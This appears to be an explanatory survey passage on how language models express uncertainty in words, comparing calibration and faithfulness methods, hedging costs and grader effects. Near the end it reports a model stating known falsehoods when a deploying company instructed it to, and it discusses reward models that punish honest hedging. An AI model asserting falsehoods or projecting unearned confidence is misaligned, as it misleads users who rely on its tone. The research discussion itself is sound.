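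Readers also disagree about what hedges mean. Tao and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 10,000 sentences that expressed varying degrees of confidence, and kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for the intended level. This left about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences still had at least three. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, but even careful ones can reasonably differ over a phrase like "I believe". A model whose wording matches the average reader's interpretation can therefore still mislead many readers. Stating a percentage avoids this ambiguity, though people don't usually talk that way.

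### Training on what readers conclude

One early method made the reader part of the training. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, answers that readers consider 70% likely after reading the model's text should be right 70% of the time. A model can therefore be calibrated for one group of readers but not for another that interprets its hedges differently.

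The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. They first had it write many paragraphs on the same topic, and another language model merged these into one summary, wording each claim according to how often it appeared. A claim found in 90% of the paragraphs would sound much surer than one found in 5%. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these summaries, which taught it to use phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of".

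They then used reinforcement learning. A separate network stood in for the reader, reading each paragraph and assigning probabilities to possible answers to a trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right that the capital is Canberra rather than Sydney. If its paragraph leads the reader to put probability p on Canberra and the rest on Sydney, the expected reward is

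0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)

If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct and the reader comes away believing it with probability p, the expected log score is −0.69 when p is 0.5, −0.61 when p is 0.7, −0.76 when p is 0.9 and −1.39 when p is 0.99. The best policy is therefore to leave the reader exactly as sure as the evidence justifies. Leng and colleagues' adjusted reward, by contrast, never favours an intermediate level of confidence.

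Both simulated and human readers made better calibrated forecasts from the resulting paragraphs than from those of a model trained only to be correct, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the advantage carried over to science and biomedical questions. Calibration was about as good as with GPT-4, although GPT-4 had far more knowledge. But Band and colleagues told readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer, so the results describe people who rely entirely on the model and may differ for people who combine its hedges with their own knowledge.

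### Faithful to the model or to the facts?

Other methods try to match a model's wording to its own certainty instead of to its accuracy. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, call this faithful calibration. For each claim in an answer, an AI scorer rates how decisive the wording is, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate the model's confidence by drawing 20 more answers and measuring how often they support the claim. An answer's faithfulness is

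1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

If an answer makes two claims, with gaps of 0.3 and 0.1, its faithfulness is 0.8. The overall score averages faithfulness within each of ten confidence levels and then across the levels, so a model can't score well just because it is usually confident.

The difference between faithfulness and calibration to the facts is clearest when a model is consistently wrong. If it names Sydney as Australia's capital in all 20 extra answers, the faithful wording is a plain "The answer is Sydney", and a hedge would lower its score. If a model's answers agree 90% of the time on some group of questions but only 60% of them are right, faithful wording would sound 90% sure, while wording calibrated to the facts would sound 60% sure. Faithfulness is a kind of honesty about the model's own state, but a reader deciding whether to act needs confidence that matches the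 facts. Band and colleagues trained for calibration to the facts, and Miao and Ungar also aimed for it when they steered a model's stated confidence towards a correctness probe's estimate.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and many answers sounded almost completely sure even when the model answered differently on repeated tries. Simple instructions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 when the researchers chose the best instruction for each dataset.

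Their own method, MetaFaith, uses a language model to write a longer instruction. It describes the chatbot as good at sensing its own confidence and gives examples of hedges. It raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction, mostly without reducing accuracy. The researchers also tested the hedge examples without the description. These are the scores on a set of factual questions, with ranges where two different models wrote the instructions:

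| Model | Simple instruction | Hedge examples only | MetaFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The paper calls the description of self-awareness crucial, but the examples alone produced at least half of the gain in every model.

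The scores also can't show that the hedges fell on the right answers. A model that expressed the same doubt about everything, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75, as high as any result in the table. Even a model that always sounded completely sure would score 0.5, since its faithfulness at each level would equal its confidence. Human judges preferred the answers to those given under the simple instruction 83% of the time, which is some evidence that people found them useful. But both instructions asked for uncertainty, so this doesn't show that people would prefer a hedged answer to a plain one.

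Liu and colleagues also report that methods for matching confidence to the facts can harm faithfulness. With one of these methods, SAR, faithfulness scores fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.17. But SAR estimates uncertainty rather than wording the answer, so the fall may come mainly from a change in the confidence estimate. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities to fit its accuracy, had mixed effects and sometimes improved the score. Matching confidence to the facts is a different goal from faithfulness, but this experiment is weak evidence that pursuing the first harms the second.

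### Hedging instructions and fine-tuning

Tao and colleagues measured wording against the facts. On SimpleQA, an instruction to hedge when unsure cut the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4's wording from 0.54 to 0.20, but left GPT-5's at 0.47. An instruction also depends on someone remembering to include it, so they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to hedge by default. They drew ten answers to each of 200 questions, used the disagreement among them to choose one of five levels of confidence, and trained the model on sentences written at that level. The table compares the result with the original model on SimpleQA and on NQ-Open, an easier set of factual questions:

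| Qwen3 8B | SimpleQA: calibration error | SimpleQA: AUROC | NQ-Open: calibration error | NQ-Open: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| With hedging instruction | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Fine-tuning worked much better than the instruction on NQ-Open but worse on SimpleQA, even though the training questions came from SimpleQA. After training, the model still sounded far too sure on the harder questions. One likely reason is that the training signal was agreement among the model's answers, and a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

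Models that reason at length before answering are harder to correct. In a 2026 study of seven models and five datasets, Gani and colleagues scored the faithfulness of such reasoning. The two models they report in most detail had average scores between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on how the researchers estimated confidence. These scores aren't comparable with MetaFaith's, because the new score covers only the range of confidence that each model shows. MetaFaith's instruction improved accuracy but left faithfulness almost unchanged.

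Training a model to reason can make its wording less faithful to its internal confidence. After fine-tuning on long worked solutions, Llama 3.1 8B expressed much more hesitation on graduate-level questions. Its decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence, estimated from activations, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. As a result, its faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

Those extra hedges may still have made the model's tone match its accuracy better. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, got only 47% of the same question set right, so the small Llama probably got fewer than half right. If so, a decisiveness of 0.46 was closer to its accuracy than 0.80. Gani and colleagues didn't report accuracy for this comparison, so this is uncertain, but it shows how a less faithful model could give readers a more useful warning.

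### The costs of hedging

Hedges save readers work only if they are selective. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It hedges 40 answers, 25 of them wrong, and states the other 60 plainly. A reader who looks up only the hedged answers makes 40 checks and is left with five errors. If the model hedged everything, the reader would have to make 100 checks or accept some answers unchecked. Yet a model that said "I'm about 70% sure" every time would have a calibration error of zero. Band and colleagues recognised this problem and checked that their model used a wide range of confidence levels.

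Even selective hedging has a drawback, because people are less likely to accept a right answer when it is hedged, as in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues. Readers who can check the answer lose some time, and those who can't may reject good advice.

A model can also raise its measured accuracy by making vaguer claims. When Band and colleagues asked for short biographies, their hedging models made more claims that were true but imprecise. One biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne stated as certain that he had had a "profound impact" on Formula 1, which told the reader little. It expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, but he was born in South Africa.

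Refusal is a more drastic form of caution, and it accounted for most of the drop in confident errors when Ji and colleagues steered two of their models towards doubt. If the model in the example replied "I don't know" to the 40 questions instead of hedging, the reader would lose 15 right answers and have nothing to check. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model was wrong on 12.1% of questions in a multilingual test of facts and unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% right. The model attempted fewer than half of the questions and got nearly three-quarters of those right.

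### Where recent models stand

Developers' reports from September 2026 describe a move towards answering more questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, it rewards guessing whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. That would match the penalty Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence target of 0.5. The score still wouldn't distinguish a hedged error from a confident one.

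Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed the deploying company's instructions to assert something it knew to be false. This limits how far users can rely on tone, because a model that hedges well by default may still sound sure of a falsehood when instructed to.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or judgmental caveats. However, this result comes from safety tests, where a caveat is usually a warning about harm rather than an admission that the answer may be wrong.

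These results show whether a model answered, gave in to pressure or added warnings, but not whether the confidence of its wording matched its accuracy. Tao and colleagues measured that directly in 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but those models differed so much from each other that their results are a poor guide to newer ones.

### Graders that reward an honest hedge

A model that has learned to hedge well can lose the habit if a later grader punishes hedging even slightly. In the earlier example of a reader's values, the best answer was worth 1, the worst was worth 0, and hedging was the better choice when the chance of being right was below 50%. If the grader also subtracts 0.1 from every hedged answer, hedging is better only below 25%. If it subtracts 0.2, hedging is never better. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised hedges heavily enough to put many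 right answers below wrong ones.

Making the grader ignore confidence would remove this penalty, but it wouldn't reward the model for hedging in the right places. Other pressures, such as a penalty for length, could still remove hedges. To keep tone informative, a grader needs to have correctness labels, or at least estimates of correctness made without using tone, and score the wording against them. Band and colleagues could do this because trivia questions have answer keys. Requests for advice or opinions usually don't, and a reward model's own judgement is a poor substitute if tone has influenced it.

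Whether graders should ignore confidence also depends on what the grade is for. Someone who only reads a well-calibrated model's answers can reasonably treat a confident tone as evidence that they are correct. But if that person's ratings are then used to train the model, it is rewarded for sounding sure whether or not it is right, and its tone gradually stops being evidence of accuracy. For training, it is therefore safer to judge correctness without regard to tone and to reward confidence only where there is an independent check.

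Developers would also need to keep later stages of training from undoing calibrated wording. Band and colleagues and Tao and colleagues each tested their model right after teaching it to hedge. Neither team then trained its model against an ordinary reward model to see how many of the hedges remained.
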